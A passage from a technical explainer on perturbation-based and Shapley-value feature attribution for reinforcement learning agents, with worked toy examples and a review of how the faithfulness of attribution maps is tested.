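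The first is *RISE*, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed for image classifiers. It scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible. With $N$ random masks $m_k$, each of which keeps a pixel with probability $p$,

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_k)\, m_{k,i}$$

Masking pixels independently would give an enormous number of possible masks, and the resulting speckle alone can sharply change a classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a 7×7 grid, enlarge it smoothly to image size, and shift it randomly. The enlarged masks contain intermediate values, so the score is a true average over visible pixels only if one ignores the enlargement, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes.

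The second is *LIME*, the surrogate method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, or a text into words. They grey out random sets of superpixels, or delete random sets of words, and run the model on each altered input $x_k$. They then fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from the list $m_k$ of parts that remain, by minimising

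$$\sum_k e^{-D(x,\,x_k)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(x_k) - g(m_k)\big)^2$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the altered input moves away from the original. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of parts, ten in one image example, and fits weights only for those. The fitted weights are the scores.

The table shows the results of applying these methods to L and E at (1,1), using all four possible masks equally often. LIME's linear model includes a constant term and keeps both features.

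| Method | L: obstacle | L: lamp | E: obstacle | E: lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| LIME, weight falls tenfold per hidden feature | 0 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

RISE gives the obstacle a score of 0.50 in policy L, even though L ignores obstacles. Any feature without influence gets this score, which is the average braking probability over all the masks. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same map.

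LIME's scores for E depend on how quickly the weights fall. When they fall steeply, the fit depends mostly on inputs with at most one feature hidden, and the scores approach those of occlusion. With equal weights, the features share the credit, but the linear model fits badly and predicts a braking probability of 1.22 at (1,1). Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model when the original model is strongly nonlinear near the input, and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits.

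### SARFA and the other actions

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move* to fix two faults in the blur and object methods. They illustrate both faults with a chess position in which Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen.

Both methods wrongly give high scores to features that shift the values of all actions together. Removing White's own queen, for example, makes every white move worse by a similar amount, so they mark the queen as important although it has no part in the trap. The blur method also wrongly gives high scores to features that affect only actions other than the chosen one, because its score counts changes to every action. It marks a certain black pawn as important because removing the pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, even though the value of the chosen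 move doesn't change.

SARFA first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. It measures how much the probability of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls when a feature is hidden:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{a} \mid s) - P(\hat{a} \mid s')$$

It then removes the chosen action, rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, and compares these rescaled distributions, $P_{\text{rem}}$, before and after masking. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

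$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose an Atari agent gives three actions the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and takes the first. Masking the ball changes them to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and masking the score display changes them to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

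| | Ball | Score display |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta p$ | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other actions before, rescaled | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Other actions after, rescaled | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.23 |
| $K$ | 1 | 0.81 |
| SARFA score | 0.46 | 0 |
| Half the squared change, all probabilities | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Half the squared change, all logits | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The ball's score is $2 \times 1 \times 0.3 / 1.3$, or about 0.46. The score display only swaps the two actions that the agent did not take, so SARFA gives it zero. A method that counts every output gives both features a score. On logits, which the blur method uses, the score display gets three quarters as much as the ball. (That row takes the logarithms of the probabilities as the logits. Masking could also add a constant to every logit, which would change the row without changing any probability.)

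Two versions of the formula for $K$ have been published. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) uses $K = 1/(1 + \text{divergence})$, as Puri and colleagues do, but the appendix of the study's 2021 preprint gives $K$ as the divergence itself. With the preprint's formula, the ball would have $K = 0$ and a score of 0, the same as the score display, and a feature would score higher the more it disturbed the other actions, which is the opposite of what SARFA is for.

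Even with the right formula, the correction for other actions can be very weak. Suppose masking a feature changes only the second action's Q-value, raising it enough to multiply that action's softmax weight by four. The probabilities become about (0.44, 0.50, 0.06), so $\Delta p$ is 0.26 and $K$ is 0.88. SARFA gives the feature a score of 0.40, compared with 0.42 if $K$ were 1.

It is also debatable whether such a feature should score low. In the braking example, the obstacle lowers only the Q-value of driving on, yet it is the reason to brake. SARFA gives the obstacle a high score, about 0.84, but only because $K$ is always 1 when there is only one alternative action.

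The softmax over Q-values causes a further problem for agents that take the action with the highest Q-value. If there are only two actions and their Q-values differ by 0.04, like the best two in Seaquest, a feature would score only about 0.04 even if perturbing it reversed the gap and changed the agent's choice. If all rewards were 100 times larger, the agent would behave identically, but the same feature would score 0.98. SARFA scores are therefore hard to compare between agents or games.

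### Settings that change the map

A small patch can separate a ball from a paddle, while a large one hides both and gives them the same score. The best size is hard to guess. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for five methods on ten states from a DQN agent playing Pac-Man, and ranked them by a test of faithfulness. For the blur method, a radius of 2 pixels ranked first and 7 ranked last, but 9 and 10 ranked above 4. People often adjust these settings by hand until the map looks reasonable. Huber and colleagues warn that this can produce convincing maps that do not match the agent's reasoning.

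The fill colour determines what the map measures. Most Atari games have a nearly black background, so a black patch is like deleting an object, whereas a grey patch is more like adding one. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels. Blurring adds less, but it may also remove too little, since Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Blurring also does nothing to a uniform area, and it changes the edges of a large object more than its interior. Huber and colleagues found that maps made with one kind of fill, even blurring, did well mainly when the test used a similar fill.

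None of these fills can show that an absence mattered. An empty file in chess can be the reason for a move, but there is no piece on it to remove. Puri and colleagues suggested adding pieces to measure this, but did not try it.

LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so its explanations depend on how the image is divided into superpixels (segmentation). If the segmentation algorithm puts the ball and part of the wall in one superpixel, LIME cannot score them separately, however many samples it uses. Some features also don't correspond to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain that model's predictions.

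RISE and LIME scores also depend on the number of samples, because two runs draw different masks. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations have sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another, but still reported some noisy maps.

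RISE has trouble with Q-values because its formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, $pN$, instead of the actual number. With 1,000 on-off masks and $p = 0.5$, the two numbers typically differ by about 3%. If every Q-value is near 15, as in Seaquest, this error alone moves each pixel's score by about 0.5, far more than the 0.04 gap between the best two actions. Dividing by the actual number, or explaining the difference between two Q-values, would largely avoid the problem.

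### The cost of one map

Perturbation methods need many runs of the policy for each map. Greydanus and colleagues reduce the number to 256 by blurring around only every fifth pixel of an 80×80 frame in each direction. Object saliency needs fewer runs because a frame contains few objects. Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ runs for $k$ objects, though $k + 1$ would be enough, since the unmasked run is the same each time.

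Huber and colleagues timed the other methods on one graphics card with 84×84 frames. For their main comparison, they chose the best settings that took no more than about three seconds per map. The frame and patch sizes determine the number of runs for each of the first three methods in the table.

| Method | Setting | Altered inputs per map | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2×2 black patches | 1,764 | 2.8 |
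| Blur | Radius of 3 pixels | 784 | 2.6 |
| SARFA | Black circles, radius of 2 pixels | 1,764 | 3.0 |
| RISE | 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| LIME | About 200 superpixels | 2,000 | 2.1 |

At three seconds per map, mapping an episode of 1,000 frames takes 50 minutes. Finer maps take much longer, about 11 seconds each for occlusion with one-pixel patches and about 23 seconds with one-pixel blurs. LIME's time varied most, reaching 34 seconds with a segmentation algorithm that can produce many small superpixels. Larger networks also take longer to explain. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception image classifier.

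### Masked frames as off-distribution inputs

During training, an Atari agent sees only frames that the game draws from its internal state, which includes the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks. A mask edits the pixels after the frame is drawn, so the result may not correspond to any state of the game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen say that such changes are not "naturalistic" and that the network's function may not be well-defined on the resulting images. The network still returns an output for these images, but its training gives no reason to expect that output to be sensible.

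If a grey patch over the ball lowers the probability of moving left by 0.3, part of the fall may come from hiding the ball and part from adding a strange grey square. The score doesn't separate these effects. Placing the same patch on an empty part of the frame helps to check for the second effect, because any change there must come from the patch. The check is rough, since a network may react differently to a patch near the paddle than to one in a corner.

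This problem is worse for methods that hide more of the input, because the altered images are less like the training frames. RISE hid about half of each image in Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments, and LIME's samples include images that are almost entirely grey, though it gives these less weight. Smaller or blurrier changes stay closer to the training frames but leave more information in place, so a low score may only mean that the network could still detect the object.

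Painting an object in the background colour can avoid the problem only when the game could have drawn the frame without that object. Puri and colleagues note that SARFA could remove the paddle from Pong, which never happens in play. In chess, they skip any removal that would make the position illegal, such as removing a king. Stockfish can also evaluate an unusual legal position by searching ahead from it, whereas a trained network can only generalise from the inputs it was trained on. SARFA's results with Stockfish are therefore weak evidence that its maps of Atari agents are equally reliable.

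## How are Shapley values computed for an action?

For policy E, which brakes for either the obstacle or the lamp, occlusion scores both inputs zero and LIME's scores depend on its weighting. Like LIME, the *Shapley value* method hides features in combination, but it averages the results by a fixed rule. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a game.

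Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order. The second to join always creates the majority, and each party is equally likely to be second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the difference in seats.

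For an action, the players are the features and the payoff is an output of the policy, such as the probability of braking. Let $v(C)$ be that output when the policy has only the features in the set $C$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins, over all possible orders of adding the $n$ features in the full set $F$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

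The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. For policy E at (1,1), with missing inputs set to 0, the first input added raises the braking probability from 0.02 to 0.98, and the second doesn't change it. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.96/2 = 0.48.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between having all the features and having none.
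- Linearity: if a policy is a weighted mix of two others, its scores are the same mix of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference to $v$ get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that never makes a difference to $v$ scores zero.

Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Dividing the total equally among all the features would satisfy those three and still give credit to a feature that has no effect.

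Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so 16 features have 65,536 subsets and 36 have about 69 billion. Each subset also requires an average over many states. Beechey and colleagues treat a 4×4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as the practical limit for exact calculation.

### Estimating the scores from a sample of subsets

The simplest shortcut is to draw random orders of the features, add the features one at a time in each order, and average the changes each feature produces. A change in a probability lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of a score after 1,000 orders is at most about 0.03.

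*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), fits a linear surrogate to the policy's outputs on different subsets, as LIME does. It chooses the weights so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the problem as minimising

$$\sum_{C} w(C)\Big(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

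Subsets with very few or nearly all of the features get the most weight. With 16 features, a subset containing one feature gets 3,432 times the weight of a subset containing eight. LIME instead gives a subset less weight the more features it leaves out.

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the policy exactly on both. Software can use a large constant such as a million instead (*shapr*, 2025). For policy E at (1,1), KernelSHAP's surrogate predicts the correct braking probability of 0.98, unlike LIME's with equal weights. But when only one input is present, KernelSHAP's surrogate predicts 0.50, while the true probability is still 0.98. The two methods happen to give the same scores with two features, but they generally differ with three or more.

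KernelSHAP can estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. It uses each sampled subset to estimate every feature's score, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) names as the method's main advantage. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders does for similar accuracy.

Using fewer features also reduces the computation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a network to compress four stacked Atari frames into 16 numbers and computes Shapley values for those. This makes the calculation manageable, but a high Shapley value only identifies one of the 16 numbers, and someone still has to find out what on the screen affects it.

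### What replaces a missing feature

A network needs a value for every input, so $v(C)$ has no meaning until someone decides what to put in place of the missing features. The calculation for policy E used a baseline of zero. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the two most common approaches instead average over values from data. *Marginal* filling draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones. *Conditional* filling draws them only from cases that match the known features. With $f$ for the policy's output, $X$ for a random input from the data and $\bar{C}$ for the missing features,

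$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{\bar{C}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\big]$$

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a function of two inputs that always returns the first. In the driving example, this function is a policy that brakes exactly when $x_1 = 1$, a version of policy O without the randomness. Half of its training inputs are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The table gives the average braking probability at (1,1) for each set of known features, followed by the Shapley values.

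| | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obstacle known | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the obstacle | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the lamp | 0 | 0.25 |

The columns first differ when only the lamp is known. Marginal filling sets the obstacle to 0 half the time, which produces the off-distribution input (0,1). Conditional filling always sets the obstacle to 1, because in the data a lit lamp always comes with an obstacle. This avoids off-distribution inputs but gives half the credit to a lamp that the policy does not use.

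This is consistent with the nullity axiom because the axiom concerns $v$, and under conditional filling, learning that the lamp is lit raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a nonzero conditional score does not show that the function depends on the feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the definition of $v$ "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley methods. The two fillings agree only when the features are independent.

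### The case for each filling

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal filling on causal grounds. To find out what an input causes, one sets it to a chosen value without affecting the other inputs. They distinguish the features of the world from the numbers the algorithm receives. An obstacle on the road may well cause the lamp to light, but anyone with access to the policy can change the input for one without changing the input for the other. Marginal filling measures the effect of such a change and does not require knowing how the features influence each other in the world.

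Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with conditional filling and used marginal filling only as an approximation, which assumed that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling is the right choice, and that trying to "improve" it with better conditional estimates is a mistake. Marginal filling is also easier, since it needs only a sample of past observations. Conditional filling needs a model of how the features vary together, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes as difficult to estimate.

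The main objection to marginal filling, which also applies to masked Atari frames, is that it evaluates a model on inputs it was not trained to handle, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out. Beechey and colleagues consider a change in a policy's output uninterpretable if it comes from a state that cannot exist. They also doubt that scoring ignored features at exactly zero matters much in practice, because a neural network usually uses every input to some extent.

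Their positive argument for conditional filling is that, among all rules that use only the known features, the conditional average predicts the policy's action probability with the smallest mean squared error. A feature's score then measures how much knowing that feature helps to predict what the policy will do, whether or not the policy reads the feature.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers want a feature to get credit even when it matters only through its relation to other features. Someone checking whether a hiring model disadvantages a group might want this, because a model can do so without taking group membership as an input. Other researchers find such credit paradoxical. The paper favors neither way of filling in missing features, since it finds that both introduce serious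 problems.

Conditional filling uses the policy's outputs only on inputs that actually occur. Its main strength is that this protects against the bank's trick with taxes and income, because the extra term is zero for every real applicant. Marginal filling pairs one applicant's income with another's taxes, so it gives both features enormous scores. The main weakness of conditional filling is that it cannot distinguish policy O from policy L, again because it uses only inputs that occur.

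For finding shortcuts, marginal filling seems the better choice only when the recombined inputs could arise later. A lamp can fail, for example, and the policy will then receive (1,0). Someone looking for a shortcut feature needs to know how the policy responds to that input, even if training did nothing to make the response sensible. Taxes that bear no relation to income, however, won't appear in a real application.

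To avoid filling in hidden features, Beechey and colleagues consider training a new policy for each subset of features, but such a policy solves a different problem from the original and may not resemble it. A placeholder value for "missing" is meaningless to a network that wasn't trained with it. In 2022, Wäldchen and colleagues trained policies with hidden features, but limited how many they hid to keep training stable. Beechey and colleagues object that some features matter only when many others are hidden.

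### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Before 2023, researchers mostly applied Shapley values to reinforcement learning by running SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's software package, on a value function or a policy. Beechey and colleagues examined what the resulting scores meant and proposed the framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). They argued that much of the earlier work left unclear what it was explaining, and that none of it explained how features affect an agent's return.

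*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* uses a grid of four states in two rows to show the problem with a value function. The agent starts in the bottom row and reaches the goal by moving north twice. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so the Q-value of moving north is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the top row, with an average of 8.5. In a bottom-row state, learning the agent's vertical position $y$ lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the horizontal position $x$ is known, so $y$ scores −0.5. But moving north is best in every state, so an agent that could not see $y$ would still go north and get 8, and the score reflects only the change in the prediction.

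Running SHAP on the policy explains the agent's choice, but not whether the choice mattered. It can also give misleading results if the output is the number of a discrete action. If 0 means left, 1 means stay and 2 means right, averaging left and right gives "stay", an action the policy may never take. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by attributing the probability of each action separately.

SVERL defines a different $v(C)$ for each of three questions. All three use conditional filling, with averages over the states that the policy visits.

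- Behaviour: the average probability of the action over states that match the known features.
- Outcome: the expected return if the agent uses those averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state being explained, and its normal policy everywhere else.
- Prediction: the average estimated return over states that match the known features.

The outcome version is the new one. It requires working out what would happen if the agent had to act on less information, which running SHAP on a value function does not do.

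Beechey and colleagues' 2025 paper illustrates the computation with an agent that starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 is directly east of state 1, and states 3 and 4 and the goal lie in a line north of state 2. Each move gives a reward of -1, including moves into a wall, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. The agent goes east from state 1 and north from every other state. It passes through state 1 in half of its episodes and through states 2, 3 and 4 in every episode, so state 1 makes up 1/7 of its visits and the other three make up 2/7 each.

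Suppose the agent is in state 1 but knows neither coordinate. It goes north into the wall with probability 6/7, so it wastes six moves on average before going east, and its expected return is 0 instead of 6. If it knows only $x$, it must be in state 1, so it goes east and gets 6. If it knows only $y$, it could be in state 1 or state 2, so it goes east a third of the time and has an expected return of 4. These returns are from the paper, and the values in the other two columns of the table come from applying its definitions to the same state.

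| Known in state 1 | Behaviour: probability of east | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of $x$ | +0.76 | +4 | −1.19 |
| Shapley value of $y$ | +0.10 | +2 | −0.52 |

State 1 is the furthest from the goal, so learning the coordinates lowers the estimated return. But the agent needs them to find its way out, so both coordinates have positive scores for behaviour and outcome. The prediction scores therefore don't show whether the agent would do better without its coordinates.

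A true reading can also have a negative outcome score, as $y$ does in state 2 (−0.17). An agent that knows only $y$ gives more weight to being in state 1, so it goes east into a wall more often than an agent that knows nothing.

In another example from the paper, an agent can re-roll either of two dice to reach a total of at least 10. When the dice show 3 and 6, the prediction scores are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6. Across all states, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it, so Beechey and colleagues suggested using such scores to guide behaviour.

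Behaviour scores explain how an action's probability in one state differs from its average over the states the policy visits. An agent that always takes the same action therefore gets zero for every feature. Qian, Guo and Zhao found negligible scores throughout for one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents, which only ever took one action. For the same reason, each feature's scores average to zero over the visited states, so a summary of many decisions has to use absolute values or some other weighting.

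Even experts can misread Shapley values. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the scores of $x$ and $y$ in a taxi game, then explained the swapped scores by considering only some of the feature combinations. They corrected the mistake in 2025 and warned that Shapley values measure statistical contributions and do not reveal an agent's internal reasoning.

### Learning to predict the scores

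KernelSHAP solves a new least-squares problem for every input. *FastSHAP* (2021) instead trains a network to output the scores, so that each later explanation takes a single forward pass. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) adapts this idea to SVERL and calls the result FastSVERL.

To explain behaviour, FastSVERL trains two networks on states that the policy visits. The first takes a state with some features replaced by a marker and is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities. Different states can look the same once those features are hidden, so the best prediction is the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is the conditional $v(C)$. The second network outputs a score for every feature and is trained on KernelSHAP's least-squares problem, with the first network's predictions as targets. A final correction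 spreads any remaining error equally over the features so that the scores add up to the right total. Outcome scores need a third network to estimate the return of an agent that acts on partial information.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy of these estimates on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour averages, the outcome averages and the outcome scores. A mean squared error of 0.01 would put a typical estimate off by 0.1, which is not negligible for a probability. The outcome scores were less accurate when they used the earlier networks' estimates instead of exact values.

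They measured speed in training updates. In tests on grids of different sizes, the number of updates needed grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. On three larger versions of Mastermind, with 24, 30 and 36 features, the two behaviour networks together needed about two million updates per version, although the largest has at least 280 billion states. These games are too large to compute exact values, so the results show that training converges but not that the scores are correct. For one position in the largest game, recent guesses scored highest and unused rows scored near zero, which seems plausible but doesn't show that the scores are faithful.

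A variant omits the first network. Each time $v(C)$ is needed, it picks one random visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's probability of the action in that state. Single samples are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

Scores computed while a policy is still learning need to keep up with its changes. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent in the small Mastermind game. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error in the prediction scores rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50.

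All of these experiments used games with discrete states. With continuous sensor readings, two stored states will rarely share exactly the same value of even one feature, so there may be no matching states to average over. The networks must then estimate the average from similar states. Beechey and Şimşek call this a key challenge and suggest learning a model of which states the policy visits, but they have not tested one.

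## How is the faithfulness of an attribution tested, and how do the methods score?

Anyone can check an attribution for policy O or L against the policy's formula, but an ordinary trained network has no such formula. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), if we knew what was important to a model, we would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the attribution map changes, hide the high-scoring features and see whether the output changes, or measure how much the map changes when the input barely changes. They sometimes also train networks whose dependence on the input features they know in advance. A bad attribution can score well on any of these tests.

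### Randomising the weights

An attribution should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

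Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. *Guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A crisp outline of a bird in such a map is therefore evidence only about the photograph.

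For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird stayed visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, and the absolute scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order. When the researchers compared signed scores instead, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

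Passing this test is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that returned fresh noise for every network would pass, and so would one that always highlighted the wrong object, as long as its map changed with the weights. Failing the test may not show that a method is unfaithful either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing both a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one central object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both outline that object, which makes them hard to tell apart.

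### Deletion and insertion

*Deletion* hides features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. *Insertion* starts with all features hidden and restores them in the same order. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so the usual summary is the area under each curve. The table shows both for policy L at (1,1), with hidden features set to 0.

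| Ranking | Braking probability under deletion | Area (lower is better) | Braking probability under insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp first (correct) | 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Obstacle first | 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.26 |

The correct ranking does better on both curves. But the curves depend only on the ranking, so scores of (0, 0.96) and (0.95, 0.96) do equally well, although the second pair gives nearly full credit to an obstacle that L ignores. For policy E, which brakes for either input, the two rankings tie.

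Researchers who work on text often use two measures, which Sarpong and Commey describe. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the output when the top features are hidden, and *sufficiency* is the fall when only the top features remain. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores count as faithful, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose a vehicle's braking force is 0.4 if a lamp is lit, plus 0.6 if a camera and a radar both detect an obstacle, and all three inputs are on. One explanation ranks the camera as most important and another ranks the lamp first. Hiding the camera lowers the force by 0.6 and hiding the lamp lowers it by 0.4, so the camera explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the camera lowers the force by 1.0 and keeping only the lamp lowers it by 0.6, so the lamp explanation scores better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating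 Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such reversals between accepted measures as a practical problem for auditors.

Some evaluations also check completeness, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods with this property built in pass trivially.

The more serious problem with deletion is that the network was never trained on inputs with parts removed. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labels 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network they trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike its training data. Any ranking, even a random one, then seems to find important pixels, because accuracy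 falls whichever pixels are deleted.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) tests attribution maps for language models that read images. It reports deletion and insertion scores only for the top-ranked 10, 20 and 30% of the image, because off-distribution effects are less likely to dominate when masks are small.

### Retraining on what is left

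Hooker and colleagues' own remedy, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels lacked. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods this way on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each altered dataset.

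Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but two variants of it, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they appear, because the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. A correct attribution for policy L assigns all importance to the lamp. But if the lamp is removed from the training data, a new policy will learn to brake for the obstacle and drive just as well, so the lamp will appear unimportant under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can have this effect. They suggest testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last feature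 carrying the information is removed.

Their demonstration on artificial data has a similar flaw. It uses 16 features, of which four carry information about the label, and a deliberately bad ranking that puts the other 12 first. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell almost at once, which made the bad ranking look accurate, whereas with retraining it held until the first informative feature was removed. But in their formula all 16 features share a noise term, so a fitted linear model will generally use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on those 12 features, and the early drop in accuracy correctly reflected this.

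*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps. A likely cause is that a network can guess missing pixels from their neighbours when they are scattered, but not when they form a solid patch. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so the bias may explain part of these two methods' lead.

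Another approach is to train the network on masked inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs with those changes. Under this definition, masking tests can't establish faithfulness for an ordinary Atari agent, because the agent was never trained on masked frames.

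### Stability under small changes

If two inputs are almost identical, their attributions should usually be similar. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, measure this with *relative input stability*. For an input $x$ with scores $e(x)$, and nearby inputs $x'$,

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

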